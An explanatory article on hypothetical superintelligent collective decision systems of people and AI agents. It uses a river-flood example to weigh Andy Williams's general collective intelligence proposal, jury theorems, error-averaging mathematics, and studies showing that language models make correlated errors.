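# Superintelligent collective decision systems: what AI-assisted groups could solve, and whom they would serve

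## What a superintelligent collective decision system would be

A superintelligent collective decision system is a hypothetical group of people and AI systems that makes decisions together, and makes far better ones than any member could alone. The idea combines two older ones, collective intelligence and superintelligence. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or make decisions by combining what its members know and do. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond that of humans. Andy Williams proposes a platform that he calls "general collective intelligence". *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents software from Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, as a possible route to something similar.

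Suppose three districts along a river must choose one of three flood plans. The plans differ in how much water they hold back and which areas would be worse off. Engineers know the state of the embankments, farmers know which fields flood first, and no one person knows all of it. A town meeting, a panel of hydrologists, or a computer model could make the choice. The hypothesis is that some combination of people and machines would choose better than any of these, and that the same combination would also do better on other questions, such as schools.

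Weaker forms of collective intelligence are common. Thomas Malone, writing in Asian Management Insights (2023), broadly defines "superminds" as groups of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent, and he includes companies, governments and the editors of Wikipedia. Gupta (2022), in *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence*, requires the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which excludes groups that are good at only one thing. A group can also exceed an individual in the volume of work it does without exceeding them in ability. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the examples of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any one person in it. If the ten therapists never confer, they are no better at treating a given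 patient than one therapist alone.

The AI members of such a system would mostly be language models, or programs built around them. A language model is a program that developers train to predict text. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers currently train a large network on a very large body of human-made data, tune it in several further stages (to follow instructions, for example), and then freeze its parameters. In use, the model can reason step by step, look things up and use other software. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on the social platform MoltBook, each of which has a memory and runs a loop of browsing, posting and responding. An agent in the flood case might fetch the river-gauge records, run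 a simulation and send the result to the other members. A personal agent would do this kind of work for one resident, whose knowledge or interests it represents inside the system.

### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three ways a system could exceed human intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. The flood system would be a collective superintelligence, although some of its members might also be speed or quality superintelligences.

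In *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace lists two ways to improve a collective: add more intellects, or organise them better. Collectives do best on tasks that people can break into parts and work on in parallel. For example, a hundred inspectors can check a long embankment by each taking a stretch. Designing the flood plan is much harder to divide, because a wall that one district raises can push water onto the next. Bostrom suggests, in a passage reproduced in Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence*, that unless a loosely integrated collective first made itself more intelligent, it might never solve some problems of this sort, those with many interdependencies and no steps that anyone can check separately.

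Grace goes further and doubts that the collective form has any advantage of its own. Splitting up work requires communication, she argues, so a single fast mind should be able to do whatever a comparable collective does, at least as well. The one exception she considers is diversity of knowledge and approach, but she gives it little weight because a fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. That seems right for approaches but much less so for knowledge. A fast mind somewhere else lacks the information a farmer has gained from watching her own fields for thirty years. The case for including people in a collective rests heavily on this kind of information, including what people want.

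Bostrom set the threshold for collective superintelligence far above any collective of the early twenty-first century, including large companies, though he granted that present-day humanity might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. The explainer *are corporations superintelligent* agrees that companies can do cognitive work far beyond one person, such as designing every part of a smartphone, if the work can be divided into pieces that one person can handle. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives another reason not to call companies superintelligent: they persist in errors that market traders can see, because the traders have no way to profit from correcting them.

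In their June 2026 Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues define an artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The AI system must reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They use "collective" to mean the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, whether it came from the whole group or from its best individual.

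The standard is therefore itself an idealised collective. Software that only helped people coordinate better would move them towards that standard, but it is hard to see how they could exceed it unless the software also added something people lack, and AI members are the obvious candidate. The same report lists the coordination of many AI agents among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, though it leaves open how much near-identical language models gain from working as a group.

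It also mentions but sets aside a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people makes virtually no difference to its performance. That definition matters more for a mixed system than for a pure AI. If the people in the flood system no longer improved its forecasts, the reason to include them would have to be something other than skill, such as their right to a say in what happens to their homes.

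### The working parts

A parish council and the most ambitious collective decision system have the same basic parts: members, information channels, an aggregation rule, an objective and a way to carry out decisions. Researchers often use a coarser scheme. Li and colleagues, for example, adopt one from Malone that covers who takes part, what tasks they attempt and how they interact. The five-part division makes it easier to identify which part has failed.

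The members are whoever contributes knowledge, judgement or preferences. In the flood case they might be residents, engineers, officials and AI agents. Their number matters less than it seems to, because a thousand members who have all read the same newspaper article add little to what one of them knows.

Information channels determine who learns what from whom, and conversation works best as a channel in small groups. Rosenberg puts the ideal size for a thoughtful discussion at about four to seven people, and reports that above fifteen or twenty it becomes a presentation by one person to the rest. In an hour's meeting, six people can each speak for ten minutes, but six hundred people get only six seconds each. Organisers can get round this by collecting a number or a ballot from each person, which is easy but loses the reasons behind the answer. They can also split the crowd into small groups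 and carry points between them, a job that AI agents do in Rosenberg's "conversational swarms". The limit is looser for AI members. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive or politician who could more or less literally talk to every employee or voter.

An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns members' judgements or preferences into one group result. Examples include taking a majority vote, averaging estimates, using a market price, or having a chair decide after hearing everyone. The choice of rule is separate from the choice of channels. The three districts could hold the same debate and reach the same opinions, yet end up with a different plan because they counted those opinions differently.

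The objective is what the system is trying to bring about. "Choose the best flood plan" is too vague to be an objective, because "best" could mean the least damage in money, the fewest lives at risk or the most even spread of losses, and these can favour different plans. Many human groups never write their objective down and instead argue it out case by case. When software does part of the deciding, the objective has to be explicit in some form, or the software will pursue whatever its training and instructions happen to favour.

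Execution is the step from a decision to an effect on the world. Organisations are often slower at it than the people in them. In Grace's example, when somebody steals chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retailer, an employee can react at once, but the company applied its own intelligence months or years earlier, when managers set up the procedures. The more execution a system controls, the more harm its mistakes can do. If it only recommends a flood plan, officials can still refuse, but if it can release the money and open the sluices, a mistake in any of the other four parts takes effect on the river.

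### The best-member test

Much of the older research asks whether a group does better than its average or median member. For a decision system this is a weak standard, because the group could often have handed the decision to its best member and gone home. The stricter requirement is the best-member test. Li and colleagues write it as an inequality:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Here fᵢ is what member i produces working alone on a problem, n is the number of members, and I is the structure of interaction, meaning both the channels and the aggregation rule. The function g gives what the group produces. The inequality holds when the group's result is better than the best result any member achieves alone, which assumes that individual and group results can be scored on the same scale. Li and colleagues add that the group must do this without a predefined hierarchy or protocol, because they wanted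 to know whether collective intelligence arises spontaneously among AI agents. A designed decision system has a protocol by definition, so the inequality applies to it without that condition.

A group can beat its average member without beating its best one. For example, the engineer forecasts that the next flood will peak at 6.1 metres, the farmer forecasts 7.5 and the AI agent forecasts 5.3. The river then reaches 6.0 metres, so their errors are 0.1, 1.5 and 0.7 metres, an average of about 0.77. The mean of the three forecasts is 6.3, an error of 0.3, which is well below the average member's error but above the engineer's. The median is 6.1, which only ties with her. With an odd number of members, the median is always one member's forecast, so on a single question it can never beat the best member.

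If the AI agent does worse and forecasts 4.5 metres, the mean becomes 6.03, an error of about 0.03, and the group passes. The group improves even though one forecast got worse, because the agent's error (1.5 metres too low) now exactly cancels the farmer's (1.5 metres too high), leaving only a third of the engineer's small error in the mean. Passing or failing on one question may therefore be luck. Among a thousand guessers, someone will usually land very near the truth by accident, and a group that has to decide beforehand can't rely on a "best member" it can identify only afterwards. A fair test compares the group's average score over many questions with that of the member who did best over the whole set. The median can pass that test too, since a different member may give the middle forecast each time.

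Once AI systems join the group, its best member may well be one of them, so Rosenberg says the goal should be to outperform every participant, human and AI. He argues that methods that pool people's answers rarely do this, because they settle on the most popular solution instead of the best. This criticism fits votes better than averages, since an average can be a number nobody proposed, like 6.3 in the flood example. Rosenberg also has a commercial interest in criticizing these methods. But his standard is the right one, because if an AI agent forecasts floods better alone than the assembly does with the agent in it, the assembly is making the forecast worse.

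Besides passing the test, a superintelligent group must outperform both its members and outsiders by a very large margin, across many kinds of problem. Three poor forecasters can pass the test together and still be less accurate than a competent hydrologist in the next valley.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

The forecast was an easy case in one respect, because people could check it against what the river did. Which flood plan holds back the most water is also a question of fact. Members may disagree, and the evidence may be poor, but there is a correct answer to measure them against, so the best-member test applies. Which district should bear the losses, however, is a question of value. Nobody can determine from a gauge reading whether upstream farmers should lose their fields to keep the town downstream dry. Before anyone can score an answer to that question, somebody has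 to fix the objective by saying what counts as a good outcome and for whom.

In practice the two kinds of question are mixed together. Whether the embankment is safe depends on the chance that it fails in a given year, which is a matter of fact, and on how much risk is acceptable, which is a judgement. What residents want is also a matter of fact, and a survey or a personal agent might find it out quite accurately. But better surveys do not determine how to weigh one resident's wishes against another's.

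In another passage that Pollock quotes, Bostrom says that his definition of collective superintelligence does not imply that a more collectively intelligent society is better off, or even wiser, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right. He imagines a large, efficiently coordinated organisation of knowledge workers that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglects precautions against a catastrophe that could end everything, grows explosively for a short time and collapses. The flood system could also go wrong, on a smaller scale. It might forecast every peak correctly and pick the plan that best meets its objective, yet flood the same district every time because the objective gave that district's losses too little weight.

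## The proposal for a general collective intelligence

General collective intelligence (GCI) is Andy Williams's name for a hypothetical software platform that would join a group's members into a single reasoner able to work on any problem the group has. *Andy E. Williams, MSc*, a promotional biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, describes him as a physics graduate and former IBM architect who founded the Nobeah Foundation. He has written most of the work on GCI. *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (2025) proposes a different scheme with the same initials.

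Williams acknowledges in *Turning the Cacophony of the Internet's Tower of Babel* that adding opinions to a group does not ensure that they converge on a more intelligent one. Software can help combine them, but each tool suits one kind of question, such as diagnosing patients or managing farm resources. *A Model for General Collective Intelligence*, also by Williams, calls this narrow problem-solving ability. A general collective intelligence (GCI) would hold a library of such methods and choose among them, so the river districts could use one to forecast the flood and another to plan their schools. An earlier proposal, *Advances towards a General-Purpose Societal-Scale Human-Collective Problem-Solving Engine*, described groups as working in a shared space of problems and solutions. Williams adds a definition of intelligence and an argument that a group's intelligence could grow exponentially.

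### Thinking as movement through concepts

In the model, every concept is a point in a "conceptual space", and every piece of reasoning is a path from one point to another. A problem is a missing path. The flood districts, for example, have the concept "a peak of 6.1 metres" and need a chain of reasoning that leads to the concept "a plan that keeps the school dry". A group's conceptual space pools the concepts of all its members, so a chain could start from something only the farmer knows, pass through the engineer's model of the embankment and end with an official's budget. Williams adds a "fitness space", which tracks how well the system performs its functions. A mind may move unpredictably between concepts, but its fitness has to stay within bounds or it stops working.

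He also lists the basic operations of thought, including storing a concept, recalling it and detecting a pattern. He argues that these can express any reasoning, because pattern detection covers intuition, and patterns can also represent AND, OR and NOT, which are enough to build any logical procedure. This may be right, but it is a weak result, because a laptop's circuits are also built from AND, OR and NOT, and knowing that does not help anyone choose a flood plan.

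Williams's *General Collective Intelligence and the Transition to Collective Super-Intelligence* treats intelligence as the volume of conceptual space that a system can cover per unit of time. Williams compares a computer program to a rod that extends its programmer's reach in one narrow direction. A faster computer only makes the rod longer. General problem-solving ability would let its owner extend rods in every direction, including towards the design of better computers.

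The measure behind this image has no unit, and Williams gives no procedure for finding how far apart two concepts are. Language models place words and sentences in numerical spaces where one can measure distances, but those distances reflect how people use words, while Williams's would have to reflect how hard it is to reason from one idea to another. Williams's *Defining and Quantifying an Exponential Increase in General Problem-Solving Ability Within Groups* treats an IQ of 100 as 100 units of volume, and the same volume for a group as its c factor, a statistical measure of how well a group does across different tasks. But IQ places a person relative to other people, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice as much intelligence as someone who scores 70.

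Coverage is also an odd thing to maximise, because a system could cover a great deal of the space by considering a million flood plans and still recommend the worst one. Williams acknowledges that the conceptual space, and the idea that a question's difficulty is a distance in it, still need experimental confirmation.

### Where the exponential growth comes from

The promised huge gain depends on generalisation. In the model, a general concept such as "vehicle" occupies a large region of the space, and this region contains the narrower concepts of cars, buses and trucks. Williams argues that as a mind learns to generalise more widely, it reaches a point at which one generalisation contains both the start and the end of a given problem. Any concept inside that region can then connect with any other, so the number of reasoning paths rises as the square of the number of concepts.

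The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of concepts, which is much slower than exponential growth. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. To get faster growth, Williams needs to count every path between two concepts as a new concept that can form pairs of its own. Ten concepts and their 45 pairs then make 55 concepts. The next round brings the total to 1,540, and the round after that to about 1.19 million. This is faster than exponential growth, and he describes it as a possible "big bang" in the group's conceptual space. Williams thinks that a change of the same kind separated human from animal intelligence, and that GCI would be the next one.

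The calculation includes every pair of concepts, useful or not. For example, the path between "gravel" and "Tuesday" counts as a new concept, which is then paired with others. The number of concepts could therefore grow very rapidly while the number of useful ones barely increased.

Even if all the new paths were sensible, the group would still have to search them. Suppose a line of reasoning has five steps and can go to any concept at each step. With 10 concepts there are 10⁵ (a hundred thousand) possible paths, and with 100 concepts there are 10¹⁰ (ten billion). If only one path solves the problem and the group has to search blindly, ten times as many concepts make the search a hundred thousand times longer. Ten times as many people searching in parallel, without overlap, would shorten it only by a factor of ten. The larger group finds a solution sooner only if the number of good paths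 grows about as fast as the number of bad ones, or if something guides the search.

Generalisation could be that guide, which is probably the best argument for this part of the model. An engineer who knows that any barrier sends water somewhere else can rule out a whole family of walls without examining each one. If general concepts cut a five-step problem to two steps, a group with 100 concepts has 10⁴ paths to try instead of 10¹⁰. But this gain comes from having fewer paths, whereas Williams counts the growing number of paths as the gain. He also wants the platform to score each line of reasoning for fitness, and a good score would narrow the search too. He doesn't show how the platform could produce one without first doing much of the work of solving the problem.

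His numerical estimate of a collective superintelligence does not grow exponentially either. Williams gives each person 100 units of volume and assumes that people share a proportion X of their ideas with a proportion Y of other people. For a population of N, the volume of the collective space is then

V = 100 × N × (1 − X) × (1 − Y)

If X and Y are both 0.25 and the population N is 7.5 billion, V is about 421 billion. He takes this to be the intelligence a group would need to cover the whole space at the pace of a conversation, but concedes that a different assumption about pace could change the figure by orders of magnitude. V is proportional to N, so doubling the population only doubles V.

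The figure depends even more on how ideas overlap. If humanity consisted of four equal camps, each with its own stock of 400 units of ideas, and each person held a random 100 units from their camp's stock, any two members of a camp would share about a quarter of their ideas. Everyone would share ideas with a quarter of the population, as Williams assumes, but the whole collective space would be only 1,600 units, however large the population grew.

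He also suggests a test for this level of ability. A program would generate 421 billion questions of about equal difficulty, and the group would answer a random sample of perhaps 7,500. But each question is easy enough for one person, so people who never confer could get through all 421 billion by answering about 56 each. A good score might therefore reflect only the group's size. Questions that nobody can answer alone would be a better test.

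### What the platform would contain

Williams's platform has three main components: a portable model of meaning, a private data store for each member, and one or more personal agents for each member.

The model of meaning is meant to let people exchange understanding, by which Williams means a concept together with the reasoning that gives it its sense. When the farmer tells a planning meeting that her lower field always floods first, the others have to guess what follows from that. A portable model would also include what she knows about the soil, the ditch and the slope, in a form that the engineer's software could combine with its own data or reuse for a field elsewhere. A language model could do something similar by explaining her remark to the engineer, but the engineer would still have to interpret the text. A complete model of meaning that anyone can share is much harder to build.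 In *Deducing the Properties Required by General Collective Intelligence Platforms*, Williams acknowledged that the extensive library of such models did not yet exist, and he proposed starting with approximations.

The private store would keep a member's data, processes and identity under that member's sole control. The personal agents would take part in the group's reasoning at a speed and scale that no person could manage. In Williams's sketch, someone puts a question to the group, and each member, or the member's agent, checks for relevant information or methods, including methods from other fields that they could generalise. The platform then finds incentives for people to contribute, compares the solutions and returns the best one. He imagines that people might eventually run millions of copies of their agents.

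The group can use what the farmer knows only if her agent discloses some of her private store in the shared space. But a series of answers about drainage, each harmless on its own, may together reveal that she is preparing to sell the field. Somebody has to decide how much the agent may disclose, and if the farmer has to approve every answer herself, the group loses the speed that the agents provide.

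The rest of the design concerns how to choose among methods. Williams requires the platform to describe each method by what it does, break it into reusable parts, score how well each part works, and record which parts work best in which settings. The platform must also remain stable as it adapts. A vote, a market and an expert panel could each be an entry in the library. This is a sensible idea, and it does not depend on the conceptual space, since a council could keep such a record on paper. However, the platform cannot score how well a method works on questions of value until the group has defined its welfare.

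### Good and bad hive minds

A platform this capable could serve a few people as easily as everyone. Williams (2022) argues in *Please check out this collection on ScienceOpen on Hive Minds* that all technology optimises outcomes either for the group or for particular individuals or organisations. He calls a group that decides as one system a "good" hive mind if it optimises for all its members, and a "bad" one if it may harm the group to benefit a few. Either kind could be superintelligent. Nobeah Foundation's *General Collective Intelligence Platforms and the Hive Mind* compares the bad kind to the Borg of *Star Trek*, who are slaves to a queen, and the good kind to the protective network around the Tree of Souls in *Avatar*.

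Williams believes that today's groups are bad hive minds by default. He argues, in part, that a group with no measure of the best outcome for the whole cannot reliably achieve it, and so its members belong to a bad hive mind. The premise is plausible, since a group cannot reliably choose the best plan if it cannot tell which one is best. But the conclusion does not follow, because a group that fails to serve all its members may, like a committee that picks a plan at random, be serving no one rather than a few of them.

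Groups can also do a lot of good without a complete measure of human welfare. People eradicated smallpox without agreeing on how to add up welfare, since nearly everybody was better off without the disease. Having a measure doesn't guarantee good results either, because whoever defines it can bias it.

Williams also argues that people who make decisions for a group want above all to avoid failure and ridicule. He says they therefore turn down new and complex solutions, even vastly better ones, except in an emergency or when the new solution protects them from blame. This behaviour is familiar from committees, but he offers no data on how common it is. These motives explain caution better than favouritism. An official who rejects an untried flood barrier to protect her career may be protecting the town as well, because untried barriers sometimes fail.

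The division into two kinds leaves out institutions that turn private aims to common benefit. A timber merchant who only wants to make money may still send planks to a flooded town because prices there have gone up. No one in a market has to aim at the good of the group or measure it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to describe how a price condenses complicated conditions into something that buyers and sellers can act on without understanding them. Elections and bureaucracies also condense scattered information, imperfectly but usefully. The economist Glen Weyl goes much further, holding that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems, as Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports.

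Williams could answer that markets do badly when costs fall on people outside the bargain. Someone who builds a flood wall upstream doesn't pay for the cellars it floods downstream. Elections have a similar weakness, since a majority can vote for a plan that ruins a minority. So markets and elections are evidence against his claim that groups are bad by default, but they don't refute it for the problems he cares about most, such as poverty and climate change, where private and common interests diverge. Governments can also act on such problems without a GCI, as when they tax the people who build the wall or make them compensate the people downstream.

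### The technology gravity well

Williams expects the default to get worse as technology advances. *General Collective Intelligence as a Platform for Computational Social Systems* describes a feedback loop in which the owner of a new technology gains an advantage in one field, earns more from it, and buys more technology, which widens the advantage. If the money and tools are also useful in other fields, the advantage spreads to them. A technology with general problem-solving ability, such as an advanced AI system, could give its owner an advantage in every field at once, and Williams predicts a "free fall" towards inequality.

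Williams calls this the technology gravity well. He argues that so few organisations would eventually control technology that nobody could reliably deploy a decentralised system like GCI, and that the time for building one may therefore be limited. His example is web3, a family of internet services that run on blockchains. Its designers meant it to decentralise control, but he thinks it is concentrating wealth among those who design the platforms.

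Williams's remedy is "dynamic decentralisation", in which the platform gives each task to whichever member is best able to do it at the time. He draws a comparison with the brain. If one neuron could do all the processing, it could take all the energy and leave the others to wither, but a body does not let its parts waste away to enrich a few. He also expects that under a GCI, people who do not cooperate in the common interest would gradually lose decision-making power. That would reverse an incentive he objects to, but it would also give whoever measures cooperation a good deal of power over everyone else.

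Williams often uses the body as a model. In the discussion under *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall*, which he posted in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum, he points out that single cells cooperated only on simple things such as protective slime, while multicellular bodies evolved eyes and brains. But human groups are less unified than bodies, because nearly all of a body's cells descend from one fertilised egg and share its genes, so their interests almost coincide, unlike those of three districts along a river. Looser groups do solve some problems together. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) gives the examples of ant colonies that choose nest sites and meerkats that watch for predators, but these are a few particular problems, and Williams wants a group that can solve any problem.

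The feedback loop is familiar, since successful firms do spend their profits on better technology. But to show that the fall is irresistible, Williams would have to show that the forces opposing it are too weak to stop it. Rivals copy inventions, patents expire, and governments tax profits and break up monopolies. Whether these checks would hold against the owners of very capable AI is a serious question, but the hypothesis does little to answer it because it gives no rate of fall and no way for a society to tell that it had passed the point of no return. Williams describes his analysis as purely theoretical and lists the lack of research confirming the gravity well among its limitations.

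### Proof, tests and the staged build

Williams anticipates that readers will want proof that GCI would work. According to his model, a chain of reasoning can be too long, or draw on too many fields, for one mind to follow, and this proof might be such a chain. Then no individual could write or understand it, and people might need a GCI to grasp the case for building one, which he calls a "chicken and egg" problem. He adds that appeals to intuition would not solve this, because readers might want successful examples from more fields than one team can cover.

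Some proofs are too big for one person. The classification of the finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, runs to thousands of pages by many authors. Hardly anyone has checked it all, but mathematicians accept it because different people can check different pieces. A proof of Williams's claim would also have to be checkable in pieces before it could convince anyone.

Even if Williams is right about proof, researchers could apply the best-member test to a GCI group without following its reasoning, just as someone who has no idea how a chess program works can still see that it wins. His argument becomes a problem when he uses it to explain away missing evidence, because if acceptance and rejection both support the theory, neither is evidence for it. Williams writes that the neglect of his work reveals a lack of collective intelligence in science. He also takes the fact that no organisation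 has launched or assessed his development programme as a sign that organisations cannot reason collectively.

The same disagreement came up under *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall*. A commenter who suspected the ideas had some merit complained that the post read like marketing and asked for mathematics. The commenter then pasted in a critique in which Claude, a language model, requested pseudocode, numerical predictions about scaling and conditions that would show the theory to be false. Williams offered to send an algorithm and some case studies privately, and replied that a community that accepts only this kind of evidence may shut out the ideas it needs. He has a point that a full proof is too much to demand in a forum comment, but it is reasonable to ask for a predicted growth curve because the theory's central claim is about growth.

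He responds by proposing to build in stages. One person or a small team would make the few functions they can manage and use them to achieve a visible improvement on a specific problem. That would draw in more people, who would add functions and take on a broader problem, and so on. Williams (2022), in *Approximating an artificial general intelligence or a general collective intelligence*, gives another reason to start small: large centralised organisations generally have little incentive to invest in GCI, whatever its benefits to everyone.

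This is a much better answer than the argument about proof, because each stage would produce something that outsiders could check. But it would not settle the main claim quickly. Williams calls improvement on one problem narrow ability. And if the exponential gain begins only once the group's generalisations span its whole conceptual space, the early stages could succeed or fail without providing much evidence about that gain.

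So far the evidence consists mostly of designs. The most developed is a programme for agricultural livelihoods, the first of ten planned phases. Williams projects from a conceptual case study that it would increase impact per dollar by up to 750 times, but he says elsewhere that no organisation had launched it. He states that GCI "has not yet been implemented", and there appears to be no working platform or independent test of the model. The 2025 LessWrong post mentions partial prototypes, such as small knowledge graphs and toy models, and attributes the lack of further progress to a deadlock in which funders want proof before they will pay for the scale that proof requires. In the title of another post, Williams asks why nobody can test his hypothesis that AI alignment may need a functional model of intelligence.

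Researchers could run a first test without building the whole platform. They could give groups of 5, 10, 20 and 40 people an early version of the shared model and personal agents, and give other groups of the same sizes the same AI systems with an ordinary chat channel. All the groups would work on the same wide range of hard problems. If Williams is right, the advantage of the groups with the shared model should increase with group size, and the number of problems they solve should rise faster than their membership. If they level off at twenty people, as other groups do, he would have to explain why the faster growth should start at some larger size.

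## Combining judgements: when a group knows more than its members

Williams expects a group's ability to grow faster than its membership. Mathematicians have studied pooled judgements on questions of fact extensively, and simple pooling methods produce nothing like that growth. A group improves as it adds members, sometimes quickly, but it levels off well short of perfection if the members tend to make the same mistakes.

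### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved the first jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, such as whether the river will pass six metres this week. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that the others are. Under these conditions, and with an odd number of voters to avoid ties, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

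Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), a total of about 65%. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%, because the share of correct votes settles near 60% as the group grows and rarely falls below half. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

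The assumption of equal ability matters for the best-member test. If a hydrologist who is right 90% of the time votes with two neighbours who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. It would take about forty such neighbours, voting independently and without her, to match her accuracy. But if nobody can tell who the hydrologist is, a large group may still be the safer choice.

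Independence is the harder assumption to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not make their votes independent, because the votes still have common causes. Voters read the same reports, use the same concepts and sit in the same hot room, and if the river gauge is faulty, it misleads everyone who relies on it.

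The entry also gives a corrected theorem, in which the group's reliability rises with size but only up to a limit that depends on the evidence. Suppose the evidence about the river is good five times out of six and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right 65% of the time when it is good and 35% of the time when it is misleading, which is still 60% overall. But 101 voters are now right about 83% of the time instead of 98%. A million voters would do no better, because the majority of a large group is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

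Discussion might help a group if one member knows that an instrument the group relies on is faulty. It gives each member more sources to judge from, but it also makes their judgements more alike. Yang and Sandberg (2023) report in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* that letting people exchange information improved group results in some experiments and worsened them in others. They suggest that the effect depends partly on how many people rely on what others think and how the network connects them.

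### Averages

When the answer is a number, a group can average its members' guesses. There is an exact identity for this case, and it requires no assumption about independence:

(group's error)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of their guesses

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their mean is 105, so the group's squared error is 25. The members' errors are −20, 10 and 25, whose squares average 375. The guesses differ from their mean by −25, 5 and 20, whose squares average 350. The identity holds, since 375 − 350 = 25.

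The average squared error of a group's members always equals the variance of their guesses plus the squared error of the group's mean. Each member's error is the sum of two differences, one between the guess and the group's mean and one between that mean and the truth. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero across the group because differences from a mean add up to zero, leaving only the two squared terms.

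Since a variance is never negative, the group's squared error can't exceed the average of its members' squared errors. But it can easily exceed the best member's squared error. In the example, the group happens to do better than its best member, with an error of 5 against 10.

Making a group more varied helps only when the variety comes from people who err in different directions and not too badly, because the two terms on the right of the identity change together. If a fourth person joins and guesses 205, the variance rises from 350 to about 2,138, but the average squared error rises even more, from 375 to about 3,038. The group's error therefore grows from 5 to 30.

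### What shared errors do to a large group

Suppose n judges make errors of the same typical size, with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent judges would have r = 0, and the average of m such judges would have variance s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

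effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If their errors correlate at 0.3, 1,000 judges are worth about 3.3. However many more join, the total never passes 1/r, which is 3.33.

| Judges | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most surveys would be too small to detect, reduces the effective size of a group of 1,000 by more than nine tenths. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes. It also leaves out any error that is the same on every question, such as the error from a gauge that always reads half a metre high. Averaging cannot remove this kind of error.

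### How often language models make the same mistake

The value of r is especially important for a system with AI members, because developers train their models on similar text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that continues, groups of AI models will become less varied as the models improve.

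Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so judges will sometimes make the same mistake. Pooling their answers works only if their errors are independent enough. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

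On two similar sets of questions, the best single model was more accurate than the panel, scoring 84.2% against 77.7% on one and 91.2% against 88.7% on the other. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the first 1,000 questions, their answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

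The scoring is a problem because the "right" answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagree about many of these sentences. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable answers that most people didn't choose. But Kohli found a similar figure, about 2.0 effective votes, on a test with fixed correct answers that asked which of two responses was better.

Adding models doesn't help much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave similar questions to 32 models and found that the models together were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. The spread of the models' answers matched the spread among 100 people as well as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people did, and they project that an unlimited number of similar models would barely do better.

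The pattern extends beyond sentence puzzles. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to show that the group "knows" the answer. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, since at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right about 98.7% of the time.

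These results strengthen the case for including people. Suppose nine models each have an error variance of 1, and their errors correlate at 0.4. The error variance of their average is then about 0.47. Adding a tenth such model would reduce it to 0.46. Adding a farmer whose error variance is 2, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the models', would reduce it to about 0.38 if the group gave her judgement the right weight. She would improve the group's forecast more than the tenth model, even though she is a much worse forecaster than any of the models. This would no longer hold if she formed her view by asking one of them.

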